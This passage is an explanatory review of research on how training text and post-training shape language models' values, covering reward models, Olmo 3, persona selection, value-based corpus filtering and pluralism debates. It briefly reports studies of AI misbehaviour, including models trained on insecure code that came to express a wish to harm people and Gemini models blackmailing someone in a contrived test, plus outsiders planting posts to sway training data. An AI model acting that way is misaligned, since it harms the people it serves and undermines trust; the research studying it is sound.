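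A more direct test would be to continue pretraining two copies of one base model, each on text from a different community, and then train a reward model from each copy on the same preference data. Feng and colleagues' partisan Reddit corpora would be a reasonable starting point.

It is also unclear how much of a reward model's bias reaches the assistant. Christian and colleagues expect an assistant to reflect the answers that its reward model scores highest, but didn't train assistants with these reward models to check. In the *Value Drifts* experiments, PPO barely changed a model's stance on immigration even when the preference data strongly favoured one side. A reward model's subtle preference for "freedom" over "love" might therefore have little effect, unless the developer trained for longer or with a weaker penalty.

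### How both findings can hold

Bhatia and colleagues studied language models' written answers on political and social topics, mostly during supervised fine-tuning, whereas Christian and colleagues studied the scores that reward models give to single words. A model could learn to give balanced answers about immigration and still favor the word "freedom" to an unusual degree.

They also made different comparisons. Suppose one base model gives neutral answers 20% of the time and another 40%, and the same fine-tuning raises these figures to 70% and 76%. Fine-tuning has clearly had the larger effect, changing the models by 50 and 36 points, but a six-point difference between them remains. *Value Drifts* mainly measured the large changes from fine-tuning and explicitly left the role of pretraining to later research. The reward-model experiments measured the kind of difference that remains between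 models.

Pretraining probably matters more on subjects that post-training doesn't cover. In the experiment with Democratic and Republican answers, fine-tuning moved the models less on questions missing from its training data, though still in the same direction. Fine-tuning datasets contain many answers about immigration but presumably very few about whether a homeowners' association should penalize someone for a blue door. On that question, an assistant may rely more on what it learned from r/HOA and similar forums. This is a plausible guess, and testing it would require varying both the forum text and the fine-tuning data in one experiment.

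Base models may also be more alike than the contrast between Llama and Gemma suggests. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared how four Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 base models represent 66 values taken from Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models. For each model, the study calculated which values had similar internal representations, and these patterns of similarity had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. But two models can both represent honesty and fairness similarly and still rank them differently, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of difference found in the reward models.

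The same study trained models on one value at a time and found that this also changed how they acted on other values. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these side effects (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activity on examples of each value predicted them better (0.45). Training on two values with similar definitions may therefore have quite different side effects, and a developer can't rely on the names of value labels to anticipate what else will change.

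### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 is well suited to these questions because its developers released the data and a version of the model from each stage of training. In 2026, researchers used these versions to track how the 7-billion-parameter model's values changed. They gave each version about 44,000 requests that involved an implicit choice between two values from a list of 265. Another language model judged which value each answer favoured. The researchers ranked the values from their wins and losses, much as chess ratings rank players.

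The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning for instruction following and during DPO, less during an earlier round of fine-tuning on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning tasks had answers a program could check, so the model could learn little about values from them.

The important role of supervised fine-tuning fits the findings of *Value Drifts*, but the large effect of DPO fits less well. The content of the preference data may explain this difference. Fine-tuning had made Olmo 3 more cautious, partly because the data included examples of refusing harmful requests. DPO then made it more willing to comply, and safety-related values fell in the ranking. If preferred answers often help where rejected ones refuse, the pairs contain the kind of clear contrast that also changed models' values in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments with an artificial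 dataset.

Refusals also make the ranking harder to interpret. For instance, a refusal to copy a book can count as respect for intellectual property. If training only makes a model more cautious in general, it will refuse more often, and many such values will rise together. The researchers rewrote the test to avoid requests that call for refusal, but the safety-related values still tended to move together, so some of the apparent changes in dozens of values may be a single change.

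The researchers also tried to predict the changes from the training data. Their predictions were usually better than chance, but they called the results somewhat inconclusive. These value changes were mostly about safety, although Ceron and colleagues had found that political text in Olmo 3's post-training data leaned further left than political text in its corpus. An audit that labels only one dimension of a dataset can miss the dimension that training changes most.

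### Choosing among characters

Post-training may change so much with so little text because it mostly draws on what the model has already learned. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, develops this idea. To continue a forum discussion convincingly, a model has to represent the participants' goals, personalities and ways of writing. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and robots from films. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

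On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose a model initially treats the Assistant as 90% likely to be a conscientious programmer and 10% likely to be a malicious one. Training then shows the Assistant adding a security hole to someone's code without being asked. If a conscientious programmer would do this 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time, the probability of malice rises to

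(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.85.

If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters might have written it, and the example would be no evidence of malice. This matches experiments in which models trained to write insecure code without being asked went on to express a desire to harm people, but models whose training prompts requested insecure code did not. Marks and colleagues think it is probably too strong to say that all fine-tuning works exactly like this calculation.

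Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions in Olmo 3's internal activity that correspond to evil, flattery, rudeness and humour. They found usable directions after only 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant's internal activity still made it express the traits more strongly, so post-training hadn't erased them. However, the directions changed considerably during the rest of pretraining, and humour developed much later than evil. The study also covered only four broad traits, none of which is a Schwartz value.

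*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about human characters changed the assistant's traits, even though the stories contained no direct evidence of what the assistant was like. This gives some support to the view that community text matters, since forums are full of stories about people. But the stories were used in fine-tuning, where there was far less other text to dilute their effect than there is for a forum post in pretraining.

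The account could also explain why some effects of pretraining are hard to see in a base model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with pretraining designed to give a particular character the desired values. After pretraining, the two models scored 49.3% and 52.1% on a test of those values, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training that connected the assistant to the character. Testing only base models might therefore miss an effect that matters later, although this post-training was designed to bring the effect out.

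Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports more mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts, with answers from several models. They then tested for three traits that Gemini models had shown: doubting that the year was 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress when repeatedly told they were wrong.

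Blackmail and confusion about dates depended mostly on which model had written the answers. Both persisted when another Gemini model wrote the answers and largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers. Distress depended more on the choice of prompts and, apparently, on the base model. If pretraining had supplied one complete "Gemini" character for fine-tuning to select, the three traits should have appeared and disappeared together.

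One result does fit the idea of a character. Between 5% and 10% of the prompts were especially important for each of the first two traits. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The remaining answers may have preserved the trait by implying the same character, or by including milder examples of the behaviour that the researchers' filters missed, but Google DeepMind couldn't tell which.

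Marks and colleagues discuss several difficulties with their own view. Researchers may find it easier to interpret the parts of a model that come from pretraining, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is. Post-training can also teach some skills from scratch, and developers are using more of it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin toss that would decide which of two tasks the model got. It gave an 88% probability to the result that led to the harmless task and 1% to the result that led to a request for help poisoning a city's water. Across a larger set of such tests, the base model usually treated the two results as about equally likely. Post-training therefore affected how the model wrote the user's words as well as the Assistant's, which is surprising if post-training only refines a single character.

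The account is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues attribute some mistakes very unlike a human's, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to a model's limited ability to play its character. That may be right, but few kinds of behaviour would then count clearly against the account.

If the account is roughly correct, a community's influence on an assistant depends on how much its members write and whether they resemble the character that post-training selects. Marks and colleagues cite research that found the Assistant's internal representation close to those of helpful, professional people. The patient answers in "Explain Like I'm Five" might then affect an assistant's default values more than a much larger collection of arguments from r/HOA, even if the base model could imitate both communities equally well.

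## How value labels could be used to select training text

A developer with value labels for a corpus could publish them, or use them to remove some of the text, change the proportions of different communities, tag text so that the model learns which values go with it, or train models for particular communities. The closest experiments mostly used labels for safety, toxicity or topic, so they are better evidence of how these methods work than of how the methods would affect a model's values.

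All five uses depend on the labels, and a classifier that looks fairly good can still get many of them wrong. Suppose 5% of a million forum posts favour tradition, and the classifier flags 70% of those posts but also 5% of the others:

| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Favour tradition | 50,000 | 35,000 |
| Do not favour tradition | 950,000 | 47,500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 82,500 |

Only 42% of the flagged posts (35,000 of 82,500) favour tradition. The harm from the other 47,500 depends on how the developer uses the flags.

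### Documenting a corpus

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, developers list the largest web domains they scraped, so they might list reddit.com, but they wouldn't have to list subreddits or mention values.

A list of domains is also hard to interpret. In a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) found 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. The team instead sorted the documents into 24 topics and 24 formats. They had the large model Llama 3.1 405B label 80,000 pages, trained a classifier about 3,000 times smaller on those labels, and used it to label the whole sample. A developer could label values the same way, which would take far less computing than running a large model on every post.

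Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Safety Pretraining* that every new dataset should come with a "data safety report card". Theirs shows how many documents get each harm score from 0 to 5, and how many harmful phrases there are per million tokens in each of 14 categories. A value report card could give the share of posts for and against each of Schwartz's ten values, and the spread within each large community. Some of this already exists for Reddit, because Borenstein and colleagues have released their scores for individual subreddits.

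In the example above, a report card based on the raw flags would put the share of posts favouring tradition at 8.25% instead of 5%. If readers have checked enough posts to estimate the classifier's error rates, the developer can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate).

In this example, the correction gives (0.0825 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.05, or 5%, which is the right answer. But if the readers' sample had put the false-flag rate at 6%, the estimate would have been 3.5%. When a value is rare, a small error in the false-flag rate changes the estimate a lot. The correction also doesn't identify which flags are wrong, so it helps with documentation but not with choosing text.

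Developers could publish one report card of value labels for the text before quality filtering and another for the text after it. Comparing the two could reveal unintended changes in the values the text expresses, though publishing labels doesn't itself change a model's answers.

### Removing text

A developer who wanted a model to favour tradition less could delete every flagged post. In the example, this would leave 917,500 posts, of which 15,000 favour tradition, so their share would fall from 5% to 1.6%. But more than half of the deleted posts would not have favoured tradition.

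It is less clear whether the model's answers would change as intended. Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of web text, then gave them all the same assistant training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Nearly all the models then refused such requests. The team next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken assistant training, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

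| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model went along with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten versions of mildly and moderately harmful text | 33.6% |
| All of the above, plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| All of the above, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing everything except the safest text made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point difference could partly be chance, but the explanation fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained without toxic text were worse at recognising it.

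Removing text doesn't always have the opposite of the intended effect. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, found that small models wrote much less toxic text when toxic documents were filtered out of their training data. The two results are compatible, because Korbak and colleagues mainly measured what a model writes without a prompt, while Maini and colleagues measured how it handles a difficult request. A filter for tradition could likewise change what a model writes without a prompt and still weaken its answers to questions about tradition.

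In Maini and colleagues' tests, rewriting harmful pages worked better than removing them. They had a language model turn the pages into educational ones. For example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Rewriting may be a good way to keep historical facts, but it preserves a community's values poorly. The post about the blue door might become a fair-minded paragraph on why homeowners' associations have rules. A model trained on that paragraph would learn another model's account of r/HOA instead of the way its members talk.

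### Losing critics and subjects

A filter that removed all text relevant to tradition would remove criticism of tradition along with defences of it. Filtering by stance as well should help, except in forums where members mostly complain about people who disregard a value. r/monarchism may be one of these. Borenstein and colleagues' classifiers rate the forum as highly relevant to tradition and negative towards tradition, although its members presumably want to keep or restore a very old institution.

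Value labels can also put opposing groups in the same category. The same classifiers rate both r/Feminism and r/MensRights as strongly negative towards conformity. If a developer removed posts hostile to conformity, the model would lose text from both sides of a long argument about gender, but a report card might show only an increase in support for conformity.

The best check is probably to read a sample of the text the filter would delete from each large community, along with the surrounding threads. This takes time, and readers often disagree about a writer's stance, so it will catch obvious errors better than subtle ones.

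A filter can also remove a subject along with a value. Wettig and colleagues studied a similar effect in FineWeb-Edu's educational filter, which raised a model's average score on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%. When they copied only the filter's mix of topics and formats, choosing pages at random within each category, the model scored 53.8%, retaining 84% of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from the kinds of pages the filter favoured, and relatively little from its judgement of individual pages. For another quality filter, DCLM-fasttext, copying the mix retained only 35% of the improvement.

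A filter that uses value labels to remove text expressing tradition could easily end up removing text mostly by topic, such as religion, weddings and old recipes. To check for this, developers could train one model on the filtered text and another on randomly selected text with the same mix of topics, then compare the values that the two models' answers favour. If the answers were similar, the value labels would have added little to the topic labels.

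One remedy is to filter within each topic, as Wettig and colleagues did for quality. They first decided how much text to take from each category, then kept the highest-scoring pages in each. For values, a developer could keep every topic at its original share by replacing flagged posts with unflagged posts on the same topic. But with only 24 topics, the filter could still remove most of the text on a narrow subject, such as church weddings. On religion, this method would preserve the amount of text but increase the share written by religion's critics.

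### Errors that fall on one dialect

The classifier may also make more mistakes with some people's writing than with others'. Suppose 100,000 of the million posts are in a dialect that was rare in the classifier's training examples, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of those posts instead of 5%. In each group, 5% of posts still favour tradition, and everything else stays the same.

| | Posts in the dialect | Other posts |
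|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 3,500 | 31,500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,500 | 42,750 |
| Share of posts flagged | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 42% |

If the developer deletes the flagged posts, speakers of the dialect lose 13% of their text and everyone else loses 8.3%, even though the two groups favour tradition equally often. The developer might not notice, because the share of all flags that are correct falls only from 42% to 40%. C4's blocklist, which used no value labels, had a much larger effect of this kind on African American Language.

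Readers would have to check the two groups separately to detect the problem. With about 400 posts per group that don't favour tradition, they could usually tell a false-flag rate of 10% from one of 5%. The developer could then require a higher score before flagging a post in the dialect, but the classifier would miss more of the dialect's posts that do favour tradition. Adding training examples from the dialect, labelled by people who speak it, would be better.

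Both remedies require knowing which posts are in the dialect. This is difficult in practice because the dialect classifier that Deas and colleagues checked was often wrong even when it was very confident. Checking every value in every dialect would also take a lot of reading, and the smallest groups may not have enough posts to check.

### Reweighting communities towards a target

Instead of deleting text, a developer can train on more of some communities and less of others. The weight for each community is

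weight = target share / current share.

In the earlier blue-door example, 20% of the passages came from r/HOA and 80% from a home-improvement forum. If the target is 40% r/HOA and 60% home-improvement, r/HOA gets a weight of 40 / 20 = 2 and the other forum gets a weight of 60 / 80 = 0.75. The developer would use each r/HOA passage twice on average, and three quarters of the home-improvement passages once. This mix gives the 44% prediction for "fair" calculated earlier.

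Reweighting by label is less precise because some labels are wrong. In the million-post example, a developer might try to double the share of posts favouring tradition by doubling the share of flagged posts, from 8.25% to 16.5%. But 58% of the flagged posts don't favour tradition, and the unflagged posts that do would lose some weight, so the share of posts that actually favour tradition would rise from 5% to 8.4% instead of 10%.

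Wettig and colleagues tested reweighting by topic and format. They trained 512 tiny models on different mixes of topics and another 512 on different mixes of formats, then fitted formulas that predict a model's scores on two benchmarks from its training mix. They then trained a model with a billion parameters on the mix predicted to score best. It averaged 54.6% on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for a model trained on the original mix. So developers can improve a model by changing the proportions of its training text, at least on the skills that benchmarks measure.

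The best mixes for the two benchmarks were very different. The best mix for MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, gave more weight to science and technology, while the best mix for HellaSwag, which tests common sense, gave more weight to home, hobbies, fashion and beauty. A mix is only good for a particular purpose, and a developer who used value labels to choose a mix would have to decide what that purpose is, which is an ethical question.

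A developer could try the same method with a values questionnaire in place of the benchmarks. But small models tend to choose answers by their position or letter, so the tiny models' questionnaire scores might mean very little. Wettig and colleagues also warn that their predicted mixes are sensitive to noise and may not suit larger models.

The supply of text also limits how much a developer can increase a topic's share. Wettig and colleagues selected 29 billion tokens from a pool of 200 billion, so a topic could grow to almost seven times its original share before they ran out of pages. They capped the increase at 6.5 times. A developer who needs most of the pool can increase a topic's share much less before having to repeat text. If r/HOA made up 0.01% of such a corpus and the target were 1%, the model would have to train on each post about 100 times, and it would probably memorise many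 of them.

Adding new text written by a language model would avoid the repetition. Tice and colleagues point out that their method only requires adding documents to an existing training mix, and they found little effect on general ability. But the new text would reflect a language model's idea of the community.

Weights for whole communities also ignore disagreements within them. If 70% of a forum's posts about tradition have a stance of +0.8 and 30% have a stance of −0.8, the average is +0.32, which looks mildly favourable. Doubling the forum's weight would give the model more of both strong opinions and hardly any mild approval. The developer could instead weight individual posts and take only the favourable ones, but that would remove the dissenting posts from the corpus, and the developer could no longer claim to represent the community.

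### Selecting documents close to a target

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, propose selecting individual documents by their distance from a target. The target is a list of ten numbers, one for each Schwartz value, and every document gets ten numbers too. The developer keeps a document *x* if

‖**v**(*x*) − **v**target‖ ≤ *ε*,

where **v**(*x*) is the document's list of numbers, the double bars stand for distance, and *ε* is the largest distance allowed. Documents that reinforce an unwanted value get less weight. An existing model would then continue its pretraining on the selected text.

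Zhang and colleagues describe this step but report no training run that used it. They tested prompts, step-by-step reasoning, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization on two small models, and they reserve pretraining for values that none of these methods can change. One of their 20 cases fell into this category, the value of tradition in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They assigned it to pretraining because the other methods failed, so it doesn't show that selected text would have worked.

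Fine-tuning narrowly failed for tradition. It moved the model's score by 0.227, yet in a later test the team counted a smaller shift of 0.215 in another value as a success. A prompt alone was enough in 12 of the 20 cases, so a developer who only wants a particular answer in a particular conversation may have no reason to change the corpus.

The proposal also lacks a way to calculate the ten numbers for forum posts. Zhang and colleagues' formula works on answers to survey questions, which have a scale from, say, "very important" to "not at all important". Forum posts have no such scale, so a developer would need a text classifier like the one Borenstein and colleagues built, with its errors.

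Selecting by distance could also remove diversity that the developer wanted to keep. If half the documents in a corpus score 0.9 for tradition and half score 0.1, their average matches a target of 0.5, but each document is 0.4 away from it. A maximum distance of 0.3 would exclude the whole corpus. In a more realistic corpus, only documents with moderate scores would remain, and the model would learn little about how people with strong convictions think. Reweighting can reach the target average and keep both groups.

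### Tagging text

A tag describes the text that follows it, and the model learns to predict that text given the tag. Developers don't have to remove any text from the corpus. When people use the model, the developer supplies the tag for the kind of text the model should write.

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared this method, which they call conditional training, with filtering and several other methods. They trained models with 124 million parameters, very small even then, on 3.3 billion tokens. In one experiment, a classifier scored each training sentence for toxicity, and the team put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then had the trained model write after a "good" marker. The classifier gave this text an average probability of 0.0011 of being toxic, compared with 0.0141 for text from an ordinary model.

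The team repeated the comparison for leaks of personal information and for badly formatted code. Filtering also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did. Tagging reduced it much less, probably because the model still learned from the bad text. Tagging worked better when it began in pretraining than when the team added it later.

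Maini and colleagues used tags in a larger model. They inserted a warning marker at random places in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length. They also included some tagged examples in the fine-tuning data so that the model would keep using the marker correctly. While the finished model writes, a program compares several possible continuations and discards the half after which the model is most likely to produce the marker. With tags in pretraining, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with about 30% when the tags were introduced only in fine-tuning.

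For values, a tag could name a value and a stance, such as "favours tradition". Labelling errors matter less for tagging than for removal. In the million-post example, 42% of the posts with a tradition tag would favour tradition, compared with 1.6% of the posts without one. A model that learned these proportions would express the value far more often when given the tag, even though most of the tags were wrong.

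The errors could still do harm by changing the model's style. For example, if the classifier wrongly tags posts in one dialect as traditional more often than other posts, that dialect might make up 10% of the corpus but 15% of the tagged posts. The model might then learn to associate the dialect with tradition, and use it more often when the developer asks for traditional text. A developer who uses tags should therefore test for changes in style as well as in values.

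A forum's name is a simpler tag that doesn't require a value classifier. It would let a model keep the two forums' opinions of the blue door separate. Wettig and colleagues cite research in which giving models information about each page's source during pretraining improved their performance.

Choosing a default safety tag is easy, because nobody building an assistant wants the "bad" one. With value tags, someone has to decide which one applies when the user hasn't asked for a viewpoint. That choice sets the model's default values, but the developer could change it later without retraining the model, which seems to me the strongest argument for tagging text rather than removing it.

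### Models for particular communities

A developer could also train a separate model for each community. Jiang and colleagues' partisan models and Wald and Pfahler's forum models are simple examples, and they suggest that a model trained on one community's text picks up at least some of that community's attitudes. But small communities don't write enough text for this. Borenstein and colleagues required 250 posts and comments from a subreddit, which would come to about 15,000 words at the average length in their data, and a model trained heavily on so little text would mostly repeat it.

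Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, avoid this problem by training one model for many communities and giving it the subreddit's name with each question. They collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits that discuss science, finance, history, politics, or gender and sexuality. In each pair, the comment that the community preferred was posted later than the other but had at least twice as many upvotes. This rule accounts for the advantage that early comments have in collecting votes.

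Kumar and colleagues first trained reward models to predict which comment a community had preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Adding the subreddit's name raised accuracy from 63.3% to 64.5% for gender and sexuality, from 63.4% to 64.2% for politics, and from 66.1% to 66.2% for science. These gains are small, perhaps because the text often already suggested which subreddit it came from, as a question about tax brackets from someone hoping to retire at 40 would.

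They then used preference optimization to train language models on the same kind of data. Human annotators preferred the answers of models that received the subreddit's name, and giving a model the wrong name made its answers worse. The models therefore learned something specific to each community, though some of it was probably style. For example, r/AskHistorians and r/history get similar questions, but r/AskHistorians users expect detailed answers with sources. Ten value labels would not capture that difference, but a model given the subreddit's name can learn it.

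People would probably get answers closer to what their own community approves of. Someone from r/Conservative and someone from a liberal forum could ask the same question about immigration and each get a reply that suits their views. Whether that is desirable is partly an ethical question. Developers would also still need a default for users who belong to neither forum.

Privacy is another difficulty. Borenstein and colleagues point out that many online communities are safe spaces where vulnerable people share very sensitive information. A model built to imitate one support group would be much more likely to reproduce a member's story in a recognisable form than a model trained on a large corpus, where the group's posts are a tiny part of what the model learns from. A developer should therefore ask the group before building one.

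### Writers who adapt to the labels

If people knew that developers gave extra weight to certain values, some would write text to match. A company could post adverts full of phrases about family and heritage, and a political group could fill a forum with posts that the classifier reads as support for security. This is a prediction, and researchers have not observed it with value labels. But Graf and colleagues' simulation of planted comments suggests that existing filters would do little to single out such text.

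How much influence people could gain by planting posts depends on the weighting rule. If every post flagged for tradition gets a weight of 5, then 1,000 planted posts count as 5,000, and the total grows with each new post. Giving each community a fixed target share of the training text prevents this growth. If a forum with 1,000 posts has a target share of 1%, and outsiders add another 1,000 posts, the forum still gets 1%. But half of that share now comes from the outsiders, so small forums with large target shares become worth taking over.

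A developer could limit the number of posts from each account, though people could get around this by opening more accounts. The limit would also reduce the influence of the few members who write most of a forum's text. Using only text from before the developer announced the policy would be safer, but the corpus would gradually go out of date. Keeping the classifier and the targets secret would make them harder to exploit, but then nobody outside the developer could check which values it had chosen to promote.

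## Arguments about whose values a training corpus should carry

Developers who select text by the values it expresses have to choose which values to aim for, and that is an ethical decision. People who agree on the evidence could still disagree about how to choose a corpus. Some would represent everyone in proportion, some would favour better values, and others would include as much text as possible and leave values to post-training. Developers could also let communities decide whether their text is included, or simply publish what they used.

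r/vegan is a useful test case. Borenstein and colleagues found that it has a very negative stance towards conformity, and they interpret this as its members challenging the status quo. That seems plausible, although a forum can reject society's eating habits and still be strict with a member who eats cheese.

### What people value and what is right

Even when a post reveals what its writer values, which it may not, those values may be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that we can't work out how an AI system ought to behave just by studying what people do or believe, because people can be mistaken. Some want to harm others, and some have lowered their expectations. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities accept deprivation more easily. A developer with a perfect value classifier could therefore count the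 posts that favour conformity but couldn't use that count to determine how much conformity is good.

Researchers have already argued about this gap in the case of Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgements. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made mostly by educated white Americans. Delphi matched the annotators' labels on 92.8% of new examples. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

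Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, point out that many of the situations came from Reddit, including the forum "Am I The Asshole", where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Their main objection would apply to any source. They compare Delphi with a contest, described by Francis Galton in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check, but moral questions have no such answer. The average view may be the majority's prejudice, such as the hostility to Roma people that most people share in some parts of Europe. They call the method "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to take part or object.

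Delphi's developers described it as a model of the moral views people hold, not of the views they should hold. Talat and colleagues reply in the published version of their critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), that a model which tells people an action is wrong is making a moral prescription, whatever its developers intended. They accept that a collection of judgements might help describe a population's views if researchers check it against established methods such as surveys.

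Jiang and colleagues defend learning from many people because it limits the influence of the researchers' own values. But they accept that a model can pick up its annotators' shared prejudices, and they now favour combining learned judgements with principles of justice. They take this approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought we should sometimes revise a moral theory to fit common judgements and sometimes reject a common judgement as unjust. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) supports the concern about annotators with evidence that their model, Delphi, tended to mirror the principles associated with the demographic groups that had labelled its data when tested on standard morality questionnaires.

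Unlike Delphi, a base model only continues text, and plenty of that text is fiction, insult or quotation. The criticism becomes relevant when people ask an assistant what they should do, because the assistant's default values shape its advice.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether a corpus treats r/vegan fairly also depends on what the finished model is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could serve people with different values. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable, means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular viewpoint on request. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

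Here is how the three would differ if someone asked whether eating meat is wrong:

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What its corpus needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains the main reasonable answers together | Good arguments for each answer, even the rare ones |
| Steerable | Answers as a vegan or a cattle farmer would, if asked to | Plenty of text by each group, ideally with its source recorded |
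| Distributional | Says "yes" as often as the chosen population does | Opinions in the same proportions as in the population |

A developer can't always satisfy all three with one mix. If 2% of a population thinks that eating meat is wrong, a corpus that matches the population has 2 passages in 100 that say so. That might be too few for a model to learn how vegans argue. Raising the share to 30% would probably help the model answer as a vegan, but would make it a poor guide to what the population thinks, unless post-training corrected the balance.

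Even Overton pluralism requires a decision about rare opinions. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A view held by 2% of people might fail the second test, so whether the model mentions it could depend on what someone accepts as evidence in ethics. If the standard is generous, the model may present a fringe view as if it had equal support.

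*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the distributional aim as

*P*ₘ(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*ₕ(*y* | *x*, *g*),

where *x* is a question, *y* an answer and *g* the chosen group, *P*ₘ is the model's probability of giving that answer, and *P*ₕ is the share of people in the group who would give it. Researchers have to estimate *P*ₕ from a sample. If 2% of 1,000 randomly chosen people say that eating meat is wrong, the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 3%, so a developer could miss the target by half without knowing it. The paper also warns that the three aims require different evidence. A model may change its answers when someone asks it to reply as a vegan, for instance, and still not reply as vegans do.

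### Representing people in proportion

The best reason to match a corpus to a population is that nobody elected the people who build corpora. If everyone's views count equally, developers should not decide whose to amplify. Pretraining also suits this aim. As Sorensen and colleagues point out, a model learns to match the distribution of its training text, so giving it more text from a population should make it represent that population better.

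They also ask which population a general assistant such as ChatGPT should represent, and leave the question open. The choice makes a large difference to r/vegan. Suppose vegans are 2% of a country's adults and write 10% of its online text about eating animals. A developer who wants to match the country's adults would give the vegans' text a weight of 2/10 = 0.2, leaving out four fifths of it. A developer who wants to match the people who write about the subject would keep all of it. Neither would count the animals, though Gabriel asks whether the interests of animals and of people not yet born should count when deciding what AI systems should aim for. r/vegan's members might say that they write on the animals' behalf.

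A corpus that matched the people who write online would also repeat the inequalities among them. Nicholas and Bhatia (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, warn that models trained on scraped text may reinforce the dominant views online. Giving more weight to the few members of a group who do write may not correct for the silence of the rest, because those few may be unusual. Nicholas and Bhatia note that in languages with little digital text, such as Amharic and Haitian Creole, much of what exists is mistranslated or comes from narrow sources such as religious texts and Wikipedia. Giving more weight to religious texts in Haitian Creole would increase the language's share of a corpus but would add little information about what Haitians value.

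A model can also come close to a group's average opinion without reflecting the differences within the group. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, to answer as men and women of various ages from eight countries. They scored the answers from traditional to secular and compared them with a large international survey. The model's errors were among the smallest for Nigeria. But the differences it produced between Nigerians of different ages and sexes explained only 1% of the variation between the real groups, compared with 80% for Americans. The model's answers leaned traditional for every country, which happened to be close to the survey results for Nigeria but was far off for Japan. For people who write little online, being stereotyped by a model may therefore be as much of a danger as being left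 out.

A harder problem for proportional representation is that it includes common prejudices. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the more popular a harmful opinion is, the more often a distributionally pluralistic model would express it. They suggest allowing only reasonable answers. That would solve the problem, but someone would have to decide what is reasonable, and proportional representation was attractive because it avoided such decisions. The objection is weaker if the model is meant for simulating a survey or studying public opinion, because leaving out the prejudices would make the results wrong.

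### Selecting for better values

One argument for selecting better values is that developers already select. Every corpus has been filtered, and leaving it as it is means accepting whatever mix of values the filters and the most prolific writers happened to produce. Another argument is that majorities have sometimes been badly wrong. A representative corpus from the American South in 1850, if it counted only the people whom the law allowed to read and write, would have contained a great deal of support for slavery. If a developer can foresee that a model will learn such a view, it is hard to see why the view's being common should be enough to excuse teaching it.

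But the people choosing the data would come from the same society. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief almost nobody in one age can escape may seem absurd in the next. This is a reason to doubt the majority, and also any developer who is confident about which values are better. They argue that moral views improve through disagreement, as happened with slavery. A developer in 1850 who thought respect for social norms was obviously good, and removed text hostile to conformity, would have removed abolitionist writing.

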